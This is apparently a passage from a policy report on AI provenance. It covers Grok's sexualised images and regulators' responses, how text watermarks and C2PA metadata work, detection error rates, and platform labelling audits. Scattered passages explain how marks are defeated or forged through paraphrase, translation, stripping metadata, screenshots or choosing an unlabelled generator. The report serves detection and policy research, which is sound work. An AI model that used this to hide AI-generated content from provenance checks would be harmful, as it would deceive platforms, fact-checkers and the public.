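It is much less clear how much X removed. The company said it removed illegal content and suspended accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). In a July lawsuit against a user, quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, xAI said it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests. These figures do not show how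 many of the January images X took down, or how long they were visible before it did.

xAI's lawsuit accused a South Carolina man of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Elon Musk had already warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it. Users who do this are responsible for it, but they do not control which requests Grok will accept. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reports that a claim in London's High Court is testing whether the developer is also responsible for the results.

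#### What the regulators demanded

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain how it was protecting people in Britain. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risks, tried to keep people from seeing illegal images and removed them quickly once it knew about them. By 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. But Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

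In February Ofcom said it could investigate what spread on X, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. British law regulates a chatbot only if it lets users share content with each other, searches the web or can generate pornography, and even then the law excludes much of the chatbot's output. Britain's privacy regulator opened a separate investigation into the companies behind X and Grok.

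Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But by 14 October it had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not issued even a provisional finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, and that was also unresolved in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

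The Grok case weakens the argument for leaving the problem mainly to platforms. X had legal duties and access to the evidence, yet the most useful remedy was to change what Grok would generate. Supporters can fairly reply that X neglected its duties and regulators were slow to enforce them, which would be a reason for better enforcement. But even then, X would have removed an image only after someone had made it, and often after the victim had seen it.

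### What the developer can add

Few cases are as easy to trace as a public reply from Grok. The plaintiffs' law firm in a lawsuit against xAI alleges that a man used an app with xAI's technology to make sexual images of girls from real photographs, then traded them on Discord, Telegram and the file-sharing service Mega (Lieff Cabraser, 2026). None of those three companies would have seen him make the images. If xAI had detected the images, it could have reported them and helped to get hashes of them to all three.

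The developer's evidence can matter even more for text. X could see that six accounts had posted the Rybar tweets, but only OpenAI could see that one prompt had produced all six. X might have found another connection between the accounts, such as a shared device, but if they belonged to different people there may have been none. The tweets would then have looked like the work of six people with similar opinions.

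OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that it does not always know how people distribute what its models produce. In August 2026 it banned Russian accounts that had been promoting a website called the International Burke Institute. It had no power over the website or the social media accounts involved, so platforms and web hosts had to deal with those.

A workable division of duties would leave removal to the platform and require the developer to send it specific leads after confirming serious misuse. The platform should tell the developer what it decided, so that the developer learns when a lead was wrong. Neither the DSA's notice procedure nor the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires developers to send such leads.

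European regulators have started to push platforms in this direction. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission criticised Meta's handling of scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. Its suggested remedies included exchanging signals about suspicious content with trusted third parties, including banks. Meta can still contest the findings. AI developers would be an obvious addition to these third parties, provided they can match suspicious content to their models' outputs accurately enough for a platform to act on.

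## How reliably a developer can identify its own output

A developer can mistake a person's writing for its model's output, and it can fail to recognise content that its model produced. The false-positive rate is the share of content from other sources that the developer wrongly flags. The detection rate is the share of its model's content that it catches. A stricter test lowers both rates, so the developer has to trade accusing fewer innocent people against catching more of its model's output.

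Developers mostly recognise their output by checking for a watermark or comparing the content with stored copies. Watermark detection requires no record of what the model wrote, but it gives only a probability that the content came from the model. A match with a stored copy can be close to conclusive, but is possible only if the developer kept that output.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model has written "Tomorrow will be" and gives "cold" a probability of 50%, "wet" 30% and "windy" 20%. Any of the three would make a sensible sentence, and the model normally uses a random number to choose between them.

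A watermarking system replaces some of the randomness in a model's choice of words with numbers computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, so readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can recompute them later and check whether the text follows them more closely than chance would explain. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game feels the same, but anyone who knows pi can tell from a list of the moves where they came from.

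#### Aaronson's rule

In 2022, Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a way to watermark a model's text. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes his rule, then builds on it for Meta's own watermark. The key and the preceding words determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. The system calculates r^(1/p) for each token, where p is the probability the model gives it, and chooses the token with the largest result.

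| Token | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| wet | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| windy | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Here the system writes "wet", although the model gave "cold" a higher probability. With other keys or other preceding words, "cold" would be chosen half the time, which matches the probability the model gave it. This works because choosing the largest r^(1/p) is the same as choosing the smallest −ln(r)/p. When r is random, −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p, and the chance that an event happens first is proportional to its rate.

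The detector doesn't need the model or the prompt. For each token in the text, it recomputes r and adds −ln(1 − r) to the score, so a token with an r of 0.80 contributes 1.61 and one with an r of 0.40 contributes 0.51. Tokens in unmarked text contribute 1 on average, so an unmarked 200-token passage scores around 200. A developer that flags passages of this length when they score above about 234 would, in theory, have a 1% false-positive rate.

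The formula also explains why predictable text is hard to detect. The average r of a chosen token is 1/(1 + p). For a token with a probability of 30%, that is 0.77, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. For a token with a probability of 99%, it is 0.503, so the token provides almost no evidence for detection.

A practical drawback of Aaronson's rule is that the same prompt and key always produce the same reply. TextSeal deals with this by switching at random between two keys. Google and OpenAI have found other ways to vary the replies.

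#### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, chooses each token through a tournament. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), an independent study for the European Commission, describes a version with eight candidates and three rounds. The model draws the candidates from its usual probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. In each round, the key divides the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, and the system uses this division to halve the number of candidates until one remains.

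A detector with the key can check whether the text contains more favoured words than chance would produce. Puccetti illustrates this with an older, simpler watermark that uses a single list. In a marked passage about turtles, 72 of 100 tokens came from the favoured half of the vocabulary, which would happen by chance about five times in a million. In an unmarked passage on the same subject, 51 of 91 did, which could easily happen by chance.

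Claude has used a version of SynthID-Text since August 2026, starting with new models. The tournament uses a key to choose among eight candidates for the next word, so it only works when more than one word is plausible. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", nearly all eight candidates would be "Mathematica", and the key would have almost no effect on the choice.

#### textGrain

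OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, in October 2026. The key selects one of several adjusted sets of probabilities, and the model then makes a fresh random choice from that set. The adjusted sets average to the model's original probabilities.

Li Xiang, textGrain's lead author, gave a simplified example in an interview with *China Science Daily*, published as 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In it, a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average across all the keys is still 50%, but every individual key changes the chance. *SimpleMark* (2026) shows how large this change could be in principle, with one key that always gives one result and another that always gives the opposite, so that the two still average to even odds. The detector looks for this change, so it could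 not find a watermark that altered nothing under its own key.

OpenAI limits the change with what it calls an entropy budget. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and the budget sets what fraction of that uncertainty the key may remove. A larger budget makes the watermark easier to detect but makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike.

textGrain's watermark may be harder to detect than Aaronson's when people edit the text heavily. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, consider a text of n tokens in which a fraction n^(−a) still carries the watermark and the model's uncertainty shrinks as n^(−b). As texts grow longer, Aaronson's watermark remains detectable if 2a + b is less than 1. The basic form of textGrain needs 2a + 2b to be less than 1, which is stricter whenever the text is at all predictable. If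 b is 1/4, for example, a 10,000-token text would need roughly 10% of its tokens to keep textGrain's mark but only about 3% to keep Aaronson's. These results concern very long texts and ignore constant factors, so they do not predict how often OpenAI would detect the watermark in a real article. In *TextSeal2* (2026), textGrain and the paper's own watermark performed about equally well in practice.

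### Measured detection rates

OpenAI tested textGrain in all 24 official languages of the EU, using 500 prompts that it wrote in English and translated into the others. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 69.0% of the marked texts in Spanish, the best result, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. OpenAI then improved detection by strengthening the watermark in languages where the rate was below 60%.

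Detection also depends on a passage's subject and length. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports higher detection rates for passages about psychology and much lower ones for mathematics, where the model has less freedom in its wording. In *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026), Mistral reports better results for its own watermark at a much stricter false-positive rate.

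| Watermark | Text tested | Target false-positive rate | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain | Spanish | 1% | 69.0% |
| textGrain | Romanian, before strengthening | 1% | 42.2% |
| textGrain | Psychology, 200 tokens | 1% | About 80% |
| textGrain | Psychology, 400 tokens | 1% | About 95% |
| Keyrings | General outputs, 256 tokens | 0.1% | 91–95% |

The rows come from different models and texts, so the table is not a ranking. The companies' own comparisons are not much help either, because each company chose its own tests. OpenAI found that textGrain matched or beat the methods it tested, including SynthID-Text. Meta's researchers found that TextSeal beat SynthID-Text, and Mistral found that its method beat all three of these watermarks.

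There is less independent evidence on these watermarks. Puccetti reviewed the research for the Commission in January 2026, before textGrain existed, and concluded that no single method met all the AI Act's requirements. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". The company is working with researchers at Cornell, ETH Zurich and the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia to study textGrain's limits. Anthropic's explanations of how Claude's watermark works do not give a detection rate.

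Most people cannot run their own tests because both companies restrict access to their text detectors. Anthropic's is in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some others. Aaronson was "gratified" that the EU had passed its law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

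Independent evidence is better for classifiers, which look for patterns typical of AI writing and need no watermark. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four of them on a large collection of human and AI text. The best, a commercial product called Pangram, had false-positive and false-negative rates close to zero, and largely maintained this accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing its ability to detect AI text.

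On those results, a good classifier may be better than a developer's own watermark at telling whether AI wrote a short post. But detecting AI writing is weaker than model attribution, because it doesn't show whether the text came from OpenAI's model or Google's. A classifier could help a developer decide which posts to investigate, but the developer would still need its own evidence before telling a platform that its model wrote them.

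### What one flag is worth

Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce many false flags when a developer checks a lot of text. Suppose OpenAI checked a million texts, of which 10,000 came from its model and carried the watermark. At the Spanish detection rate of 69%, it would correctly flag 6,900 of them. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 990,000 texts, or 9,900. Only 41% of the 16,800 flags would be correct.

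At the Romanian rate, the share would fall to 30%. Reducing the false-positive rate would help much more than catching more of the model's texts. A detector that found all 10,000 would still raise the same 9,900 false flags, so barely half of its flags would be right. At the 0.1% false-positive rate Mistral aimed for, there would be 990 false flags, and with Mistral's detection rate about 90% of all flags would be right.

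The result also depends on how the developer chose the texts. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 suspicious posts and other evidence suggests that OpenAI's model wrote half of them. The same detector would correctly flag 345 and wrongly flag 5, so nearly 99% of its flags would be right. A watermark is therefore much more useful for checking texts that are already under suspicion than for searching an entire platform.

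In the first example, a developer that banned or named people based on a single flag from a wide search would be wrong more often than right. The flag is still a good reason to look for other evidence, such as a matching output in the developer's records. Similarly, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detected mark as a signal that Claude processed the text but "not fully conclusive".

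These calculations also leave out text that never had a watermark. ChatGPT's users outside the European Union normally get unmarked text, and some older Claude models may not mark their text reliably under certain settings. If only a tenth of the text a developer was looking for carried its watermark, a developer with a 69% detection rate would find about 7% of the total.

### What a batch of flags is worth

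An influence operation usually posts many texts, and flags on several of them are much stronger evidence than a flag on one. Suppose an investigator collects 20 posts from accounts that seem to be working together, and the detector flags at least five. If people wrote all 20 without the model, and each post had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the probability of this result would be the sum, for every k from 5 to 20, of

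C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts from 20. The total is about 0.0000014, so it would happen roughly once in 730,000 such batches.

The investigator could require five flags and still miss very few batches that the model wrote. Even at the Romanian rate of 42.2%, 20 marked texts would produce at least five flags about 97% of the time, again assuming independence and posts as long as the ones OpenAI tested.

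The one in 730,000 figure is probably too low for many real batches, because the errors may not be independent. The keyed numbers depend on the preceding words, so a phrase that appears in several posts gets the same numbers every time. If 20 real campaigners pasted in a slogan that happened to score highly, it would raise all 20 scores. In the extreme case of 20 identical posts, the detector would flag all of them or none, and the chance of five or more false flags would be one in a hundred. Supporters of a cause often copy text from a template, so this could easily happen. A developer can reduce the problem by counting each repeated phrase only once.

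The 1% rate may also be wrong for the kind of writing in the batch. If the true rate were 3%, five or more false flags would occur in about one in 3,900 batches, even if the errors were independent. The calculation also assumes that the investigator picked the 20 posts before running the detector. Someone who searched thousands of groupings for one with five flags could well find one by luck.

Even if a developer correctly identifies letters as its model's output, this shows only that the writers used the model, not that they misused it. For example, the members of an immigrant association might all have asked ChatGPT to correct the English in their letters to the council.

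### Short, exact and edited text

Short posts are hard to detect because chance affects their watermark scores more. Under Aaronson's rule, an unmarked 40-token post would score around 40 on average, but about one in a hundred would score above 56. A developer that wanted a 1% false-positive rate would therefore have to set its threshold 40% above the average. For a 200-token passage, the threshold would be only 17% above the average. Most AI-generated tweets will therefore go undetected unless the watermark is very strong.

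An investigator with a batch of tweets can add their scores together instead of testing each one. Twenty 40-token posts make 800 tokens, which lowers the margin to about 8%. A watermark could then be useful against an operation like the one that used the Rybar tweets, if the operators had used a model that marked its text. But combining scores works well only if most of the posts came from the model, and repeated phrases would still cause the same problem as before.

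Code is harder to watermark because the model has fewer choices, and a program may stop working if it uses a different symbol. A watermark can sometimes use variable names or comments instead. Anthropic says the watermark has a negligible effect on the code itself. A watermark would probably have done little to help Anthropic recognise the rocket guidance software from Yemen, which it found through the account that was using Claude.

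When Claude translates a text, the translation carries Claude's watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. For example, if a propagandist wrote posts in Russian and used Claude to translate them into English, the English posts would carry the watermark. But if someone uses a different tool to translate watermarked text into another language, the watermark is unlikely to survive, because almost none of the original word choices remain.

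Editing weakens the mark quickly. OpenAI measured this on 400-token texts by replacing some of the words with synonyms.

| Share of words replaced | textGrain detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

Li told *China Science Daily* that textGrain is mainly useful against people who copy and paste unchanged AI text. That still covers much misuse, since many people are careless or in a hurry. Other watermarks have survived more alteration. Puccetti cites a 2023 experiment by Kuditipudi and colleagues in which detectors reliably found marks in passages as short as 35 tokens after random changes to half the tokens, although the result depended heavily on how predictable the text was. The experiment used a different method and different models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could achieve the same with ChatGPT.

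A detector can also miss a watermark when the marked text is part of a longer document. Suppose someone pastes a marked 200-token paragraph into an essay, and the paragraph scores 60 points above average. The 1% threshold for a text of that length is about 34 points above average, so the paragraph would easily pass on its own. For a 2,000-token essay the threshold is about 105 points, and a detector that scored the whole essay would miss the paragraph. Meta's TextSeal searches for marked passages within a document, and Sander and colleagues found that it could still detect them confidently when unmarked text made the document ten times longer. A detector that searches many passages has more chances to find a false match, so it needs a stricter threshold for each one.

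The opposite problem arises when a person writes a text and the model only tidies it up. Axios, in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, warned that press officers who used Claude to clean up a statement could leave an AI signature on it. Anthropic says that light proofreading leaves very little for the watermark to attach to, because most of the words are still the author's. The risk grows as Claude rewrites more, and the detector cannot measure how much of the thinking was the author's.

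### Forged marks

A false-positive rate describes results on ordinary text, so it does not account for people who deliberately try to fool the detector. Puccetti describes how a person could change a few words of a watermarked text so that it says something harmful but still carries enough of the watermark to be detected. The developer's model would then appear to have written the harmful statement. People may also be able to learn enough about a watermark to imitate it in their own text, which could make a genuine leaked document look like an AI fake.

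Puccetti argues that this problem arises partly from making watermarks robust, because a mark that survives many innocent edits will also survive some malicious ones. Signed metadata is much harder to forge but easy to lose. Combining it with a watermark does not remove the problem, because somebody can strip the metadata and then alter the words.

A developer that has kept its outputs can compare the suspicious text with what its model wrote. If someone had inserted a harmful sentence, the developer would see the change or find no matching output. An outsider with only a detector could not make this comparison. A company that tells a newspaper its watermark is present should therefore explain that this does not prove its model wrote every word.

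### Images and audio

An image watermark makes small changes to the picture itself. SynthID spreads these changes across the pixels so that people cannot see them but a trained detector can recognise them. For audio, it adds a signal that people cannot hear.

OpenAI says that its image and audio watermarks can survive some changes but that cropping, added noise, format conversion and screenshots can make them harder to detect. It recommends audio clips of 10 to 60 seconds. Its help page gives detection rates for text in 24 languages but none for images or audio, although the public can use only the image and audio detectors. People who check a picture therefore do not know how often the detector is wrong.

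Even a low rate of false flags could matter a great deal if platforms began to scan everything. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary photograph in 10,000 would produce 10,000 false flags for every 100 million scanned. Even a few contested results can be awkward, as with the five pictures that politicians disputed in Full Fact's report. If those results were wrong, the politicians would have had a hard time proving it without the original files.

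When the mark is on a real photograph that somebody retouched, the developer can sometimes confirm this by looking for the original upload in its records, if it still has them.

### Searching stored outputs

Puccetti describes how a developer can identify its model's output by searching stored text. The developer keeps what its model writes. When it receives a suspicious text, it finds the most similar stored output and scores the similarity. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the developer treats the text as its model's output. It sets the threshold by testing human texts so that few of them produce a match.

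Krishna and colleagues showed in 2023 that a developer could recognise its own output by searching a store of past outputs, even after someone had reworded the text. With a store of 15 million outputs, they recognised 80% to 97% of the paraphrased ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The method worked well because it compared the meaning of the texts, which a paraphrase mostly preserves, whereas a watermark depends on particular words.

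Those results are now mainly of historical interest. If each of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025 had asked for just one answer, OpenAI would have had more than 50 times as many outputs to search within a week. A larger store contains more texts that resemble the suspicious one by coincidence, so the developer needs a stricter threshold or some way to narrow the search, such as a date. A watermark can help by reducing the number of texts to look up. In the earlier example, OpenAI could search its logs for the 16,800 flagged texts instead of the full million, and most of the 9,900 wrongly flagged texts should have no close match.

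The value of a match depends on how distinctive the text is. The reply about Sherlock Holmes and Q was distinctive enough for a warrant to specify one account, but "Thank you for sharing this important story" probably appears in thousands of conversations.

Even an exact match with a logged output does not always mean that the model wrote the text. Someone might paste in a newspaper article and ask for a corrected version, and the developer's log would contain an output almost identical to the article. The developer has to check the dates, and the prompt if it has kept it. If the text was online before the model produced its copy, the match does not show who wrote the original.

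Fingerprint matching works on the same principle. For images, the fingerprint can be a perceptual hash. These hashes produce some false matches, so a person should compare the images before accusing anyone, but a developer that has kept only fingerprints will have no stored image to compare. A user's original photograph may also match the model's edited version, which creates the same confusion as the corrected newspaper article.

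Stored outputs have a major advantage over an ordinary watermark for a developer that wants to act against an account. If each stored output has an account number, a good match identifies the customer.

### Watermarks that carry a user code

A developer could avoid storing outputs by putting the account number in the watermark. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does this, but researchers have developed several methods, known as multi-bit watermarks, in which the mark contains a message written in ones and zeros.

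*PIVOT* (2026) describes one way to write such a message. The system uses the key to give every possible token a secret rank and to produce a random-looking number between 0 and 1. It then lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, in order of increasing rank to write a 0 or decreasing rank to write a 1, and chooses the token where the number falls.

In the weather example, suppose the secret order is "wet", "windy", "cold" and the number is 0.2. To write a 0, the system gives "wet" the stretch from 0 to 0.3, so it chooses "wet". To write a 1, it puts "cold" first, from 0 to 0.5, so it chooses "cold". In both cases, each word's stretch is as long as its probability, so the model's odds stay the same. A single word is weak evidence, but the detector can judge which order better fits many words.

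A user code needs much more evidence than a yes or no. Giving 800 million accounts separate codes would take 30 bits, since 29 would provide only about 537 million. In a 200-token passage, that leaves fewer than seven tokens for each bit, and some of those tokens will be too predictable to carry any signal. Shorter codes for groups of accounts would be easier to read but would identify only the group. The developer could also check the code and its logs against each other, an approach that Puccetti mentions.

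Mistakes would also be more serious. A false positive from an ordinary watermark wrongly links a text to a company, while a misread user code could link it to an innocent customer. Developers can make the codes differ from each other by several bits, so that one wrong bit does not turn one customer's code into another's, but the longer codes take up more of the text.

Even if the developer read the code perfectly, it would identify only the account. In the GTG-50014 case, it would have identified the customer whose API key the criminals had stolen.

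## C2PA metadata, its adoption and its survival on platforms

C2PA metadata can give an outsider more information than a watermark usually does, including which model made a file and when. But it is easily lost when someone saves, converts or uploads the file.

### How a manifest works

The standard takes its name from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. The coalition calls the signed block of information a manifest, and "Content Credential" is a friendlier name for it.

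According to a C2PA white paper (2025), a manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. Assertions are statements about the file, and every manifest needs at least two. One records what someone did to the file, such as creating or editing it. The other, called the hard binding, normally contains a hash computed from the file. The claim connects the assertions to the signer, and the signature protects the whole manifest.

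When ChatGPT generates a picture, OpenAI's software computes a hash of it, creates a manifest containing the hash and a statement that AI created the picture, and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with suitable software can recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has altered even one pixel or edited the statement. This makes it stricter than a watermark detector, and an accidental match is practically impossible.

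The signature proves only that the signer held a particular key, and anyone can create a key and claim to be OpenAI. C2PA therefore uses a trust list of certificate authorities, which issue signing certificates to approved products, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to recognise a bank's website. If a checker cannot trace the signer's certificate back to an authority on the list, it should not treat the signer as trusted. Certificates expire, so a manifest can also include a time stamp from a trusted authority to show that the file existed while the certificate was valid.

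According to C2PA, a product must pass a conformance and security evaluation to get a certificate. However, Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reported that companies would at first declare their own compliance, because audits were complex and the organisers wanted to launch quickly. A trusted signature is therefore strong evidence of which company signed a file, but somewhat weaker evidence that the company's software recorded the facts correctly.

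A misleading picture can also carry a valid manifest. Someone could sign a genuine photograph of a flood and post it as evidence of a flood in a different city, and the manifest would still pass every check.

### What OpenAI's checker returns

OpenAI lets programmers send an image to its Content Provenance API and receive the main details from the manifest. OpenAI gives this example:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
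|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Detected | The file has an OpenAI manifest that records AI generation |
| Validation state | Trusted | The manifest is intact and its signer is on, or traceable to, a trust list |
| Issuer | OpenAI OpCo, LLC | The company that signed the manifest |
| Model | gpt-image | The model that generated the image |
| Generated at | 27 July 2026, 18:34:12 UTC | The time of generation |

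The API returns "not detected" for a picture that carries another company's manifest, even though the issuer field may still name that company. It also returns "detected" for some manifests that are "valid" but not "trusted". In C2PA's terms, an intact manifest is trusted only if its signer is associated with a known trust list, so a newspaper should check that the manifest is "trusted" before accusing someone.

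Like all of OpenAI's signals, the result leaves out the user and the prompt, and OpenAI warns programmers not to infer either. C2PA would let OpenAI record the prompt in a manifest as one of a picture's "ingredients", and says that optional extensions can add the creator's identity. If OpenAI used these features, anyone who received the picture could read what the customer had typed and perhaps learn who the customer was.

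### Joining, writing, preserving and showing

A company can support C2PA by joining the coalition, writing the metadata into its own files, preserving it in files that other people upload, or showing it to viewers. Companies often don't distinguish between these in their announcements, and few do all four.

OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images in 2024, and later to the output of its newer image generator and its video app Sora, which it has since discontinued. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company had become a "conforming generator", which means that C2PA accepts its product as meeting the standard. OpenAI now adds the metadata to images from both ChatGPT and its API, except those from some models it will soon retire, and to PDFs from supported tools.

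Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to the image files that Claude creates. On another company's cloud, Anthropic says, this happens only if the cloud offers Claude's file-generation features. Anyone can check a file with a free tool, described in Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, which reads the metadata on the user's own device. Because nobody has to upload the file, this protects confidential documents even better than OpenAI's checker does.

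Adobe supports the C2PA standard in Photoshop, Lightroom and Premiere (Adobe's *Content Credentials overview*). Google's Gemini also writes C2PA metadata, and Google (2025) added the standard to the Pixel 10 camera and Google Photos. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service was already writing the metadata when the Storm-2139 network made its abusive images. Cult of Mac lists Leica, Sony and Nikon among the camera makers that use the standard. A manifest can equally show that a picture came from a camera, so its presence alone is not a sign of AI. The British government announced a trial in October 2026 to help people recognise genuine government content (Government Communications' *Content Credentials*).

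Meta sits on the C2PA steering committee, but Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found in March 2026 that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its own AI site. Meta instead used an older metadata field that some other platforms did not read.

#### Apple's separate system

Apple introduced its own system for signing photographs with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. In a special camera mode, the sensor signs the raw pixels before the phone's software can alter them. Apple's servers later turn this signed "negative" into a viewable picture and sign the result. Two time stamps give the earliest and latest times the photograph could have been taken.

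Apple (2026) argues that C2PA systems attach their metadata too late, so an attacker could tamper with the picture first. It also argues that these systems can endanger photographers by linking a picture to a device or a person. Apple's Reference Image feature puts the same signature on every reference image, so outsiders cannot tell whether two came from the same phone. Apple is promoting its own product, but Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls its approach the most reliable yet seen for ensuring that a photo shows reality. Gregory works for the human rights group WITNESS and helped write C2PA's guiding principles, though Apple also briefed him before the launch.

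Apple's system cannot help a developer recognise its own model's output. It could help someone whose genuine photograph a detector has wrongly flagged, but only if they switched on the special mode before taking it.

### What happens to the metadata after an upload

The hash that ties a manifest to its file makes the manifest secure but awkward for platforms to preserve. If a platform compresses or resizes a picture, the new file no longer matches the hash, so a copied manifest would fail the check. The platform instead has to validate the original, record it as an ingredient in a new manifest and sign that manifest itself, which is much harder than deleting all the metadata. Viewers must then trust the platform's record that the original was valid, because they usually cannot check the original file.

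In October 2025, social platforms seemed to be removing C2PA metadata from uploaded videos. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube gave viewers any disclosure, labelling the video "Altered or synthetic content" in a description they had to click to read.

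The same month, Indicator ran a much larger test than that single video, publishing 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

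Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, then worked out which signals each platform seemed to read.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it seemed to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All content from OpenAI and Google, none from Meta |
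| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's C2PA metadata and Meta's older field, but not Google's C2PA metadata |
| YouTube | About 50% | All content from OpenAI, but not some images from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | Not some images from Meta |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Meta's older field, but not C2PA metadata |

The scores for LinkedIn and Pinterest are about what a platform would get if it could read metadata from two of the three generators but not the third. That problem looks easier to fix than a detector that fails at random. Google and OpenAI were using different versions of the C2PA standard, and Meta was putting its information somewhere else. IPTC recommends that every generator write both C2PA metadata and the older field, so that each platform is more likely to find something it can read. Until companies do this, someone who wants to avoid a label on LinkedIn can make the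 picture with Meta's tool.

These audits probably overstate how often platforms label deceptive content, because the testers used mainstream generators and did not try to hide anything. Someone who wanted to deceive could remove the metadata before uploading, and may even do so by accident. The Decoder, an AI news site, found that saving a Sora video with the right-click "Save as" option produced a copy without the metadata.

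The audits also cannot show how much platforms know privately. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally. A platform that does this may know that a picture is AI-generated without telling its users. Even when a platform labels a picture, removing the manifest destroys evidence. A journalist who downloads the picture cannot tell from the file which model made it or when.

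### Adding a watermark, and the February 2027 deadline

A watermark can fill part of this gap. If someone takes a screenshot of the flooded street picture, the manifest disappears but the SynthID watermark may survive, in which case OpenAI's checker can still recognise the picture. The result will probably contain less detail than the manifest would, since the fields for the model and the time are empty in OpenAI's example of a detected watermark.

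Adobe says its Content Authenticity tool stores a copy of the credentials in a public cloud and links it to the picture through a watermark and a fingerprint. If a platform deletes the metadata, a checker can use either one to find the stored copy. C2PA calls this link a "soft binding", because it can survive changes that would break the hash. It is less certain than the hash, because a false fingerprint match would retrieve another file's history. A developer that adopted this method would have to keep a record for every picture, although the record would not need to include the user's account.

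A more immediate difficulty for fact-checkers is knowing which company's detector to use. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled all but one of them.

The European Code's interoperability deadline of 2 February 2027 should make the right checker easier to find, at least for companies that have signed. A shared way to send queries could also help platforms. LinkedIn could in principle have used one to check the pictures it missed in March with Meta's detector. But the deadline applies to developers' detectors, and would not by itself make LinkedIn run such checks or show anyone the results. California's display duty for large platforms, which begins in January 2027, is more likely to do that.

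### Whether labels change what viewers believe

Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labels were effective at telling people that something is fake, according to The Washington Post. Labels may also affect how people respond. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a marketing company's guide for advertisers, cites experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which emotional posts labelled as AI-generated drew about 46 points less emotional engagement than identical posts labelled as human-made.

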